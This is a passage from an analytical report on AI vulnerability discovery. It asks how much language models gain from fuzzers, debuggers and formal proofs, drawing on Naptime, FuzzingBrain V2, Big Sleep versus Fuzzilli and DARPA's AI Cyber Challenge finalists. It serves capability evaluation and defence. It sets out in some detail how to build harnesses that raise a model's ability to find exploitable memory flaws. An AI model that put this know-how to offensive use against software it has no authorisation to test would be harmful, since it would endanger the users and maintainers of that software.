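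The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips with a different standard C library, as Anthropic acknowledges and Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The same source code produces different machine code on those chips, so the proofs don't formally carry over. They are still good evidence about bugs in the source code, since many of those would appear on any chip.

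Leip works for Zellic, a security firm developing proofs for x86 with its partner V12. The x86 standard library makes these proofs much harder. A simple program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts, and one routine for comparing text has 316 instructions instead of 14. Zellic and V12 have published a proof that covers a small program from start to finish, but it assumes one particular processor and allows for a crash during start-up.

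*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. The proofs apply to the unmodified code as compiled for 64-bit ARM chips, which most phones use. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines describing how the chip behaves and what the code should do, which people have to trust.

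A mistake in those trusted lines can still do harm, because a checker can't test whether a statement describes what the programmers wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but their argument is consistent with the logic-bug experiment, where knowing the rule made the largest difference.

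The hundreds of bugs from the Anthropic and Theorem project don't by themselves measure uplift, because Claude might have found many of them by reading the same code for as long. In the logic-bug experiment, informal proofs did no better than ordinary code review when Mythos 5 had to work out the rule itself. Machine-checked proofs are stricter and may do better. The company blog post *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes formal verification work on the Monad blockchain that uncovered bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. That is evidence that proofs can help, although the proof work may have taken far more effort than the model's review.

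Getting a model to work this way may take little prompting. Tolmach and Klaus cite a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, about asking Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of the company's software kits into a formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

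## Running the program to search for and confirm flaws

Running a program shows what it does on one input at a time, whereas a solver or a proof works out what it would do without running it. A program can be run to search for an input that causes a failure or to confirm that a suspected input causes one. Engineers built fuzzers for searching. A language model is far too slow to generate millions of inputs one by one, so it mostly runs programs to confirm suspected flaws, though it can also start a fuzzer to search for them.

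### Searching with feedback

Most fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, gives the example of a program that reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. If each number has 32 bits, a blind fuzzer would need millions of years to find the right pair, as with the 64-bit voucher number. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. When the first number is 42, the program enters a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and varies the second number. Each number then takes about 2³² tries, so the search takes about 10 days at 10,000 tries a second.

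Coverage guidance only works if progress toward a flaw makes the program run new code. The voucher function has a single condition with no intermediate steps, so the fuzzer treats a near miss like 333,331 the same as 7. The fuzzer can also miss progress within code it has already reached. Ganguly and Menzies (2025) point out in *From Coverage to Causes* that coverage-guided fuzzers often ignore inputs that would trigger a vulnerability in a JavaScript engine, because those inputs don't add coverage.

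A new fuzz driver can help find flaws that existing drivers miss. Google (2024) had a language model write drivers for projects in OSS-Fuzz, leaving the fuzzer to find the flaws. In the cJSON library, the fuzzer found a new vulnerability only with the model's driver, even though a human-written driver already tested the same function. Every line of a function can run without revealing a flaw if the failure also depends on a particular setting or state.

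### Confirming a suspicion

A run confirms a flaw only if something detects the failure. For memory errors in C and C++, the detector is often AddressSanitizer, which marks the space around each block of memory as off limits.

A report is much more useful to the person who receives it when the flaw has been confirmed. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a free scan by its models. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, signed up and received 372 reports two weeks later. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the reports came with AddressSanitizer logs and inputs that reproduced the failures. The maintainer could test every report and spotted no false positives. By contrast, AISLE's scanner, which reads code without running it, gave clearbluejar one real defect in 30 findings. The difference is very large, although the two scans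 used different models on different code.

pancake had fuzzed radare2 for years, and had already fixed everything that an OpenAI service found earlier in 2026. pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program with AddressSanitizer, runs it and checks each finding.

A harness that reports only the flaws it can reproduce will leave out real ones when the model can't construct an input that triggers them. It also needs a working build of the program, which can be hard to get for a large project.

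### How a run corrects a wrong guess

Suppose a model reads the voucher function, suspects that the price can go negative, and makes an arithmetic mistake that gives 333,331 as the voucher number. If it can't run the function, it will report the wrong number, but if it can, it will see the function return 20 and learn that its number, its theory or both are wrong.

A debugger can pause the program and display its values, showing that the left side of the condition was 1,000,000 and the right side was 1,000,003. The left side is 3 too low, and the function multiplies the voucher number by 3, so the model needs to increase the voucher number by one. A fuzzer that measures only coverage would not detect that the guess was close.

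The amount of feedback therefore matters, as well as whether there is any. From an oracle, the model learns that an attempt failed. From a trace of which functions ran, it can learn where the attempt went wrong, and from a debugger it can often learn how far off it was.

### Flaws that cause no visible failure

Running the program helps much less when a flaw produces only a wrong answer. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a library that searches text for patterns. The pattern was "any character followed by abb, or else just b", and the text was "zabb". The whole text fits the first option, but an older version of the library returned only the final "b". Nothing crashed, so a fuzzer without a further check would have missed the flaw.

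The usual remedy is a second source of the right answer. For example, an engineer can write a slow but simple version of the same algorithm and compare the two on random inputs. matklad wrote a small fuzzer for the library, which found another bug in the old version before it found this one. matklad knew what to look for, and so calls this weak evidence for fuzzing.

Comparisons of this kind suit pure algorithms, which have one right answer, but are harder to set up for a rule such as who may read a file. In the talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) describes oracles for one such rule, the separation a browser maintains between websites. Drescher also links the growing interest in logic bugs to the spread of memory-safe languages like Rust. Someone has to design each oracle, so the problem of stating the rule remains. Model-assisted fuzzing also did badly in Anthropic's logic-bug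 experiment even when the researchers supplied the rule.

### Project Naptime

In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, tried to measure the value of running code. Meta had just published CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests where a model reads the source code of a short program and has to produce an input that makes the program misbehave. Meta's researchers concluded that models were still far from doing this well.

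Glazunov and Brand (2024) objected that the tests were unrealistically hard because the model had to reply with only the input, so it could not reason in writing or try anything out. Their harness, Naptime, let the model look up functions, run Python scripts, and watch the program execute in a debugger, with AddressSanitizer enabled. Naptime also automatically checked any claimed success. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the researchers scored the best result from 1, 10 or 20 separate attempts.

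In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to make a program print a score that normal use can't produce.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

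Google's headline result was an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper, to 1.00. This compares one attempt without the tools to 20 attempts with them. With 20 attempts in both cases, the improvement is fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. But the original prompt's 0.20 came entirely from partial solutions, which a model could find by chance by varying the length of its answer. Repeated attempts alone would probably never have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score above about 0.50.

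The other tests, called advanced memory corruption, required the model to crash a program. On these tests, Glazunov and Brand also tried the original prompt with AddressSanitizer turned on, which separates its effect from that of their other changes.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | With AddressSanitizer, 1 attempt | With AddressSanitizer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
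|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

AddressSanitizer more than doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score by making the program more likely to stop when a memory error occurred. The model received the same prompt and no new information. Any score that depends on crashes can shift this way, so evaluations with different oracles may not be comparable.

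The effects of repetition and of the other tools are harder to separate because each depends on the other. For GPT-4 Turbo, 19 extra attempts added 0.06 to the score without the tools and 0.23 with them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a single attempt scored lower with Naptime than with only AddressSanitizer, and the tools helped only over many attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several theories within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient, so they relied on separate attempts to explore different theories.

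Naptime also let the models reason for longer, and the experiment did not test reasoning without tools. The gain from 0.32 to 0.55 therefore combines the effects of longer reasoning, using the tools and seeing the results. Today's models usually reason at length before they answer, so they would get part of that gain without tools.

Prompt wording also affected scores. The original prompt for the buffer overflow tests didn't mention that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts, a larger gain than it got from the whole set of tools.

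The second table uses corrected results. Some of the original programs contained an assertion that failed on an ordinary invalid character, and the oracle counted this as a crash. Models could pass by triggering this failure without finding the intended flaw. After the researchers removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

The tools did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model. On the buffer overflow tests with 20 attempts, Naptime raised its score by 0.02, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can link several tool calls reliably, although they suspect the sentence missing from the prompt also held the smaller models back.

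GPT-4 Turbo scored perfectly on the buffer overflow tests, so they cannot measure any improvement in later models. Scores on the memory corruption tests could still rise, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Naptime comparison with current models. A rerun would also be weak evidence of how well models search a real project, because every test program is short and certain to contain a flaw.

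### The FuzzingBrain V2 ablation

A newer experiment measured execution feedback on real projects. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that is the successor to an entry in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. They tested it on 40 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code from the contest's final. In half of the tasks, the system had to examine a recent code change, and in the other half, the whole project.

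The system begins with a call graph. One model agent divides the project into features, which the paper calls directions, and the system examines the most important functions of each feature first. Another agent reads the functions one at a time and lists suspicious points. It describes each point by its place in the program's logic, because models often get line numbers wrong. A third agent, the verifier, rejects the points it is sure are harmless.

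Another agent then tries to trigger each remaining point by writing short programs that produce test inputs. A targeted fuzzer runs those inputs and keeps varying the failed ones while the model prepares its next attempt. After 15 failed attempts, the agent can request a trace showing which functions ran and where the program left the intended path. A second fuzzer runs in the background throughout, starting from inputs that a model wrote.

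An execution trace can show an agent that its input never reached the faulty code. In one project, a function failed only on an unusual kind of date, and an earlier check rejected most dates of that kind. The agent's inputs looked right but didn't trigger the failure. After about 40 iterations, the trace showed that the function had never run, so the agent stopped adjusting the rest of the input and tried other dates until one passed the check. The agent needed 127 iterations in all, while Claude Code never came close to reaching the function.

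Running the program also exposed one real flaw that the verifier had wrongly rejected. The system still drew fuzzing inputs from the rejected points, and one of those led to the crash.

The full system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities. The researchers then removed one component at a time. They also identified 12 of the 40 as hard, mainly because the flaw lay deep in the program or behind another bug.

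| Configuration | Found, out of 40 | Hard cases found, out of 12 | Average time per find, code change / whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 | 12 / 18 minutes |
| Without dynamic analysis tools | 28 | 1 | 25 / 27 minutes |
| Without the verifier | 30 | Not listed here | 38 minutes / mostly timed out |
| Without directions | 29 | Not listed here | 12 / 48 minutes |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 | 24 / 31 minutes |
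| Without the targeted fuzzer | 19 | 0 | 2 / 2 minutes |

Removing the dynamic analysis tools reduced the number of vulnerabilities found only among the hard cases. With or without the tools, the system found 27 of the other 28, though it took longer on average without them. An evaluator using a benchmark of only these easier flaws would have concluded that the tools save time but don't help find more vulnerabilities.

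In that arm, the researchers removed the dynamic analysis tools, so the agents lost the information about where their inputs had gone. The fuzzers presumably kept running, because they have their own arms in the ablation. The arm therefore doesn't show what happens when a model can't run anything.

Removing the targeted fuzzer hurt performance the most, but it also removed the part of the system that runs the model's own inputs. The remaining system relied mainly on background fuzzing from model-written starting points, which found 19 flaws quickly and then little else. The two-minute average is low because it includes only easy flaws.

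The background fuzzer made 21 of the full system's 36 finds, but removing it lowered the total by only one, since the rest of the system could find nearly all of the same flaws more slowly. A tally of which component reported each flaw can therefore mislead, because it doesn't measure this redundancy as an ablation does.

The results have some weaknesses. The paper gives one result per configuration, so a difference of one or two flaws could be luck. The system found one flaw only when it ran without the verifier. The researchers chose the hard cases themselves, partly based on what made the contest's tasks difficult for other teams, and told the system which fuzz driver and sanitizer to use for each task. Every flaw in the set causes a crash that a sanitizer detects. The paper defines a vulnerability as a place where some input reliably causes such a crash, which excludes most of the logic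 bugs in the previous sections.

For a capability evaluation, the comparison with Claude Code is at least as relevant as the ablation. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found 26 of the 40. It also had the right driver and sanitizer, and a person could guide it for up to two hours per task. FuzzingBrain V2 had up to four hours for whole projects, but only one of its successes took more than two, so the difference in time limits explains little of the gap.

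By that comparison, the whole harness found 10 more flaws than a general agent that can run commands. FuzzingBrain V2 did most of its work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5, which makes the result more impressive. But both models are now well behind the best ones, and a stronger agent might trace its failed inputs on its own initiative, without a harness that provides tracing.

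### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep

FuzzingBrain V2 combines an AI model with a fuzzer. Google runs model-based search and fuzzing side by side on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which allows a comparison of what each finds.

The fuzzer is Fuzzilli, which specialises in JavaScript engines. It alters programs in a simpler intermediate language and then translates them into JavaScript, because altering JavaScript as text would mostly produce invalid programs. Fratric (2021) reported that mutating inputs using coverage feedback worked better on modern engines than generating programs from a grammar.

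The model-based system, Big Sleep, grew out of Naptime. In 2024, it found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite that Google's researchers couldn't find again with traditional fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares reports from the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the AI system Big Sleep from April to September 2026. Both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes, and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results through the same software, which sorts crashes and files bug reports.

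| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes twice, depending on what one counts. Many of Big Sleep's early reports were about configuration problems with little effect on security, which explains much of its drop between the first two rows. Fuzzilli's count falls sharply in the last row, partly because one flaw can cause several crashes that look different enough for the software to file separately. When developers fix the flaw, the extra reports close automatically.

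The last row is the fairest comparison, and Groß, who created Fuzzilli, treats it as roughly a tie. If both systems found bugs at the same underlying rate, a gap of eight or more would still be quite common. Groß doesn't compare their costs, because nobody has tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

Groß gives two estimates of how much the two systems' finds overlap. One comes from the bug tracker, where 25% of the specific bugs appeared in both systems' reports. Groß expects this method to underestimate the overlap. A likely reason is that once developers fix a bug reported by one system, the other can no longer find it. If both systems could find the same 10 bugs, but developers fixed each one before the other system found it, the tracker would show no overlap.

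The other estimate, about 60%, comes from dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These tested which vulnerabilities the two approaches could find, whether or not they had found them in practice. This avoids the race, but the estimate may err in the other direction if the model had seen some of the older bugs in training. It also covers only vulnerabilities that someone had already reported.

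Even at the higher estimate, about 40% of the vulnerabilities can be found by only one approach. Groß recommends that software makers use both. V8 is a single, unusual target with a fuzzer built specially for engines like it, so the proportions could be very different for other software.

### Finding more separately and finding more together

The V8 comparison shows that a fuzzer and a model-based system find different flaws. A team can get both sets by running the two separately and pooling the reports, without an analysis harness to connect them. The comparison doesn't show that connecting them finds flaws that each would miss on its own.

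Flaws that can be found only by using the model and the tools together count toward the model's marginal risk, because an attacker who already has the tools couldn't find them without the model. Testing the model and the tools separately misses these flaws, even if the results are added together.

Big Sleep also uses tools. It writes test cases and has to produce failures that the reporting software can check, so its 45 vulnerabilities already include the benefit of running the program. The comparison doesn't show how many it would find by only reading the code.

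Better evidence of a joint effect comes from Gondar, a system that combines model agents with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java. One agent works out how to reach a dangerous operation, and another works out how to trigger the flaw there. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer missed by itself. Removing the first agent cut the number of vulnerabilities Gondar reached from 42 to 29, and removing the second cut the number it triggered from 37 to 18. So the agents add a great deal to the fuzzer. These results don't show what the fuzzer adds to the agents, which would require running the same agents without Jazzer.

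The evidence from the cJSON vulnerability has the same gap. The fuzzer needed the model's driver to find the flaw, but a model might have found it without the fuzzer by reading the function.

FuzzingBrain V2 comes closest to showing an effect in both directions. The full system found nine hard flaws, while the version without dynamic analysis tools found one and the version without the targeted fuzzer found none. Both reduced versions therefore missed at least eight of the nine, which suggests that finding those flaws required both the model's reasoning and the results of running the program. However, neither reduced version was purely a model or purely a fuzzer. Claude Code could have built a similar loop of guessing, running and correcting for itself, but it got stuck early in both of the hard cases that Sheng and colleagues describe in detail.

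## Combined systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The first version of FuzzingBrain was a finalist in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the largest public test so far of AI models combined with classical analysis tools. DARPA launched the contest in 2023 as a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Forty-two teams entered, seven reached the final, and DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest's database and the code of all seven finalist systems. Many of these researchers were on the winning team, and others came from two other finalist teams or the organiser, so they were partly judging their own work.

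### The final round

The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects. These came from 24 open-source repositories of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on old flaws, so that models could not have memorised the answers. The systems had to search for flaws in a particular code change in 32 projects and in the whole codebase in the other 16. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

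To get credit for finding a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail when run through one of the project's fuzz drivers. The organisers supplied drivers for every scored project, and a sanitizer could detect most of the flaws. The contest therefore tested systems' ability to find a failing input much more than their ability to state a rule. Finding a vulnerability earned up to two points and a working patch up to six, with a bonus for correctly linking the two. Late submissions earned fewer points, and wrong ones lowered a team's score.

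According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, though Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25.

### Two routes to a flaw

All seven systems ran fuzzers, and in six of them a language model wrote starting inputs for the fuzzer. The model read a fuzz driver, worked out what format the program expected, and usually wrote a short Python script to produce suitable inputs. In four systems, it also wrote inputs to get the fuzzer past a branch where it was stuck.

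Five teams added a second approach, in which the model led the search. In most of these systems, models and sometimes static analysers such as CodeQL first listed suspicious places in the code and discarded the unlikely ones. For each remaining place, an agent then tried to write an input that would trigger the suspected bug. It could use information such as the path of function calls leading to the code or the output of earlier attempts, and in three systems it could also use a debugger. Those three systems also split the job between an agent that tried to reach the suspicious code and another that tried to make it fail.

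The other two teams relied on fuzzing to find vulnerabilities. One of them, Lacrosse, also had models list suspicious code, but used the list only to write patches.

All five teams that used both model-written inputs and fuzzing passed the model's inputs to their fuzzers, including inputs that hadn't caused a crash. A failed input may be only a small change away from causing one, and a fuzzer can try many small changes quickly. Three teams also gave the model data from their fuzzers on which code the inputs had reached, along with inputs that reached a suspicious place without triggering the flaw.

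### Seven designs

Team Atlanta, which won the challenge, designed its system, Atlantis, to include any technique that could contribute something unique. Atlantis ran several fuzzers and bug-finding modules side by side, and was the only finalist to use concolic execution, a form of symbolic execution that starts from an ordinary run of the program.

Buttercup, from the security firm Trail of Bits, came second and used AI models much more selectively. Its engineers divided the work into fixed steps and used a model only where ordinary tools weren't enough. They chose mid-tier models because they believed a well-divided problem doesn't need the most powerful ones. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that Buttercup cost $181 per point, compared with $263 for Atlantis.

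RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, came third. It gave models the most control, with agents that identified possible bugs, filtered them, and tried to trigger and patch them. BugBuster, from the academic team 42-b3yond-6ug, came sixth. It relied instead on fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws, and used models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs.

The table combines figures from Kim and colleagues, who built Atlantis, and Zhang and colleagues.

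| System | Final score | Flaws found | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $600 | $7,100 |

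The numbers of flaws found can include flaws that nobody planted, so they are not shares of the 63 planted ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the 28 flaws FuzzingBrain found had not been planted.

BugBuster found almost as many flaws as Atlantis while spending less than 4% as much on models. It came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. Only about a fifth of Atlantis's score came from finding flaws, and nearly all the rest came from patches and bonuses. The final places are therefore a poor guide to how well each design found flaws. Teams that spent more on models generally scored higher, but they didn't consistently find more flaws.

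### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to differences in stability. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, a large network analyser whose compiled fuzz drivers took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge from one Java project without raising an alarm.

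FuzzingBrain did well for three days and submitted nothing after the fourth day. Sheng and colleagues suspect a crash, but they couldn't investigate because most of the logs were lost along with the rented machines.

RoboDuck lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions, enough to drop it from second place to third. Its heavy reliance on AI models may have contributed, but much of the loss came from bursts of wrong submissions on a few challenges, which a stricter limit on submissions could have prevented.

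### Flaw by flaw

A system might miss a flaw because its technique wasn't good enough or because it ran out of disk space. To help separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues ran Atlantis's basic fuzzing module, which uses no language model, under laboratory conditions on each fuzz driver that could reach a planted flaw. Each run had 16 processor cores and up to six hours, and they counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it.

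| Planted flaws | Total | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found at least as many planted flaws in the lab as five of the seven systems found in the contest. The comparison favors the fuzzer, because the researchers had already chosen the right drivers, while the teams had to manage dozens of projects at once. But it shows that many of the contest's flaws could be found without a language model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system combining plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

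Java was much harder for the fuzzer, partly because many Java programs accept only inputs with a complicated structure, such as XML. The starting inputs were also worse, and some flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Of the 22 flaws that only the teams found, 15 were in projects where the system received a code change. A change narrows the search, and a model can read it and write an input aimed at the new code. Other flaws required inputs that random generation rarely produces, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or data in a particular encoding or compressed form. A model can often learn these requirements from the source code.

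Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage. Their best evidence is that Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which mostly added models to basic parallel fuzzing, found several flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Atlantis and BugBuster also used directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it gave them no unique finds on the code changes.

The gain didn't always depend on a model leading the search, though. Six systems each found between seven and 16 planted flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Lacrosse found only one flaw in total, so BugBuster must be one of the six. BugBuster had no agent looking for flaws directly, so its additional finds must have come from its extra fuzzers, model-written starting inputs or other program analysis.

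Two of the seven flaws that nobody found were in C code, behind several steps of encryption or similar transformations. The models made too many small errors working through these steps, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools could check the intermediate results. They also describe a Java PDF driver with six flaws that cause hangs or exhaust memory. A fuzzer may keep hitting a shallow hang and never reach the deeper ones. Different hangs also look alike in crash reports, so deduplication software can discard a new flaw.

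Systems missed some of the easier flaws for similarly mundane reasons. One flaw appeared only on the second execution, so systems that ran each input once discarded inputs that the organisers would have accepted. Another required a particular sanitizer, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. The systems that missed these flaws had the right kind of tool, but the oracle or the checks around it were badly set up. An evaluator who gives a model a fuzzer could make the same mistakes and conclude that fuzzing doesn't help.

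### Which component gets the credit

Kim and colleagues traced Atlantis's results to the component that submitted them. The logs contain 118 verified failing inputs, some of which trigger the same flaw.

| Component of Atlantis | Verified inputs |
|---|---|
| Basic fuzzer | 58 |
| Starting inputs supplied with the projects | 9 |
| Concolic execution | 2 |
| Generator based on a model's description of the input format | 8 |
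| Model agents that look for bugs | 7 |
| Word lists that a model suggests to the fuzzer | 0 |
| Separate C and Java systems, which mix fuzzers and models | 33 |
| Unknown | 1 |

The first three components, which called no model during the contest, together produced 58% of the inputs. In the practice rounds, by contrast, FuzzingBrain's model-led strategies found nearly all the flaws and its fuzzer found one or two, according to Sheng and colleagues.

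These results are less contradictory than they look, because credit for a flaw goes to the component that reaches it first. FuzzingBrain had a deliberately minimal fuzzer and produced most of its finds and patches within half an hour. Atlantis had much stronger fuzzing, which may have reached many of the same kinds of flaws before a model did. Its fuzzers also drew on a shared pool of inputs, some written by models, so a find credited to a fuzzer may have depended on a model. The low count for concolic execution may likewise understate its contribution, since it may have opened up code where another component then found the flaw. Only an ablation could settle how much each component contributed, and the one for FuzzingBrain V2 showed that such tallies can be misleading.

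### What the contest can show about uplift

Every team had the same tasks and budget limits, which makes the final a fairer basis for comparing systems than most vendors' claims about their own. The projects were also real and often very large. But the teams chose their own designs and differed in many other ways, so a difference in their results may not be due to design.

The scores of RoboDuck and BugBuster are hard to attribute to design alone. On Java, RoboDuck earned 31.6 discovery points, the most of any system, and BugBuster earned 21.1. On C, BugBuster earned 49.1 and RoboDuck 22.7. This fits the idea that models help most where fuzzing struggles. However, many of the C flaws that plain fuzzing could find were in projects released later in the contest, after a full disk had largely stopped RoboDuck from working. Its low C score may therefore reflect that failure as much as a weakness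 in its design.

The laboratory runs are more useful because they include a baseline of tools without a model. The combined systems together found 22 flaws beyond that baseline, and the six that worked for most or part of the contest found seven to 16 each. This is evidence that adding models to fuzzing produces uplift. The figures for individual systems are a better estimate of what one attacker might gain, because the total of 22 compares seven systems with one fuzzer. Longer fuzzing or better starting inputs would probably shrink the gain somewhat.

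The contest has no matching baseline for a model without the tools, so it can't show how much an evaluation understates a model's ability by leaving out fuzzers and analysers. With only a command line, the models might have found most of the same flaws or very few. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did no ablation, which would have meant moving the teams' techniques onto one platform and testing each with the same resources. They considered this too expensive for their survey.

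After the contest, Sheng and colleagues created a leaderboard that runs FuzzingBrain with one model at a time on 36 challenges from the practice rounds. Each run has a one-hour limit and starts with the fuzz driver that can trigger the flaw. Because the tools stay the same, the leaderboard can compare models but can't measure what the tools add to any of them.

The teams also used older models, such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and today's best models are far more capable. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, a prediction the contest can't test. They think combining models with other tools will remain useful because models still make things up and give inconsistent answers.

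### OSS-CRS and newer models

Rerunning the final with current models would be difficult, even though all seven teams released their code. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems almost unusable outside the teams that built them. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer exists. Each team had also built its techniques into one large system, so a researcher couldn't easily take the fuzzer from one and the agents from another.

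OSS-CRS is a framework for running several cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), programs that find and repair software flaws automatically, on one machine. Each system has its own limits on processors, memory and spending on AI models, and the systems can exchange inputs and patches. A researcher could use the framework to compare a model, a fuzzer and a combination of the two on equal terms.

Chin and colleagues tested the framework by moving the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis onto it, without concolic execution. They ran these on eight open-source projects, with up to 24 hours and $50 of model use for each. By March 2026, they had reported 10 previously unknown bugs, of which maintainers had fixed three and confirmed another. This shows that Atlantis can work outside the contest at a much lower cost. The test doesn't show uplift, because Chin and colleagues report no run of the same projects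 without the models or without the fuzzers. They leave comparisons between techniques, and the gains from combining systems, to future work.

The project has since adapted components from every finalist. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adopted it in April 2026 (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) describe a related benchmark, CRSBench, which combines contest challenges with new ones and controls how much each system can spend. CRSBench is well suited to an uplift experiment, provided that someone also tests the model alone. Another follow-up, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), uses the contest's Java tasks but supplies the failing input, so it tests repair and not discovery.

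The FuzzingBrain V2 experiment comes closer to filling the gap because it used newer models on 40 C and C++ flaws from the final. If these are the same 40 C flaws that Zhang and colleagues tested, plain fuzzing found 30 of them, four more than Claude Code found in the FuzzingBrain V2 experiment.

The fuzzer could run for much longer, but Claude Code had the right fuzz driver and a command line, so it could have started a fuzzer and left it running. Claude Code's lower score suggests that an agent may find less with a tool than the tool would find on its own.

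## When added analysis tools do not help

An extra tool can leave an agent's score unchanged for several reasons. The model may already be able to do the same analysis by reading the code, or it may install or write the tool itself. It may have the tool but rarely call it. Or the tool may provide information that has little to do with finding the flaw.

Together, these possibilities make a serious case that ordinary tests miss very little. If a model reads code well enough not to need added tools, or fetches its own, a test with a command line already measures most of what the tools could add. If the model ignores or misuses a tool, an attacker who gives it the same tool should get the same poor result. To do better, the attacker would need to know the tool well, and someone with that knowledge could already get a lot out of it without a model.

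### Reading instead of querying

A model and a tool are substitutes when having one reduces what the other adds. To find which functions call a given function, an agent can query a call graph, or it can search the code for the function's name and read the matching lines. The search also returns comments and unrelated functions with the same name, but a strong model can filter those out.

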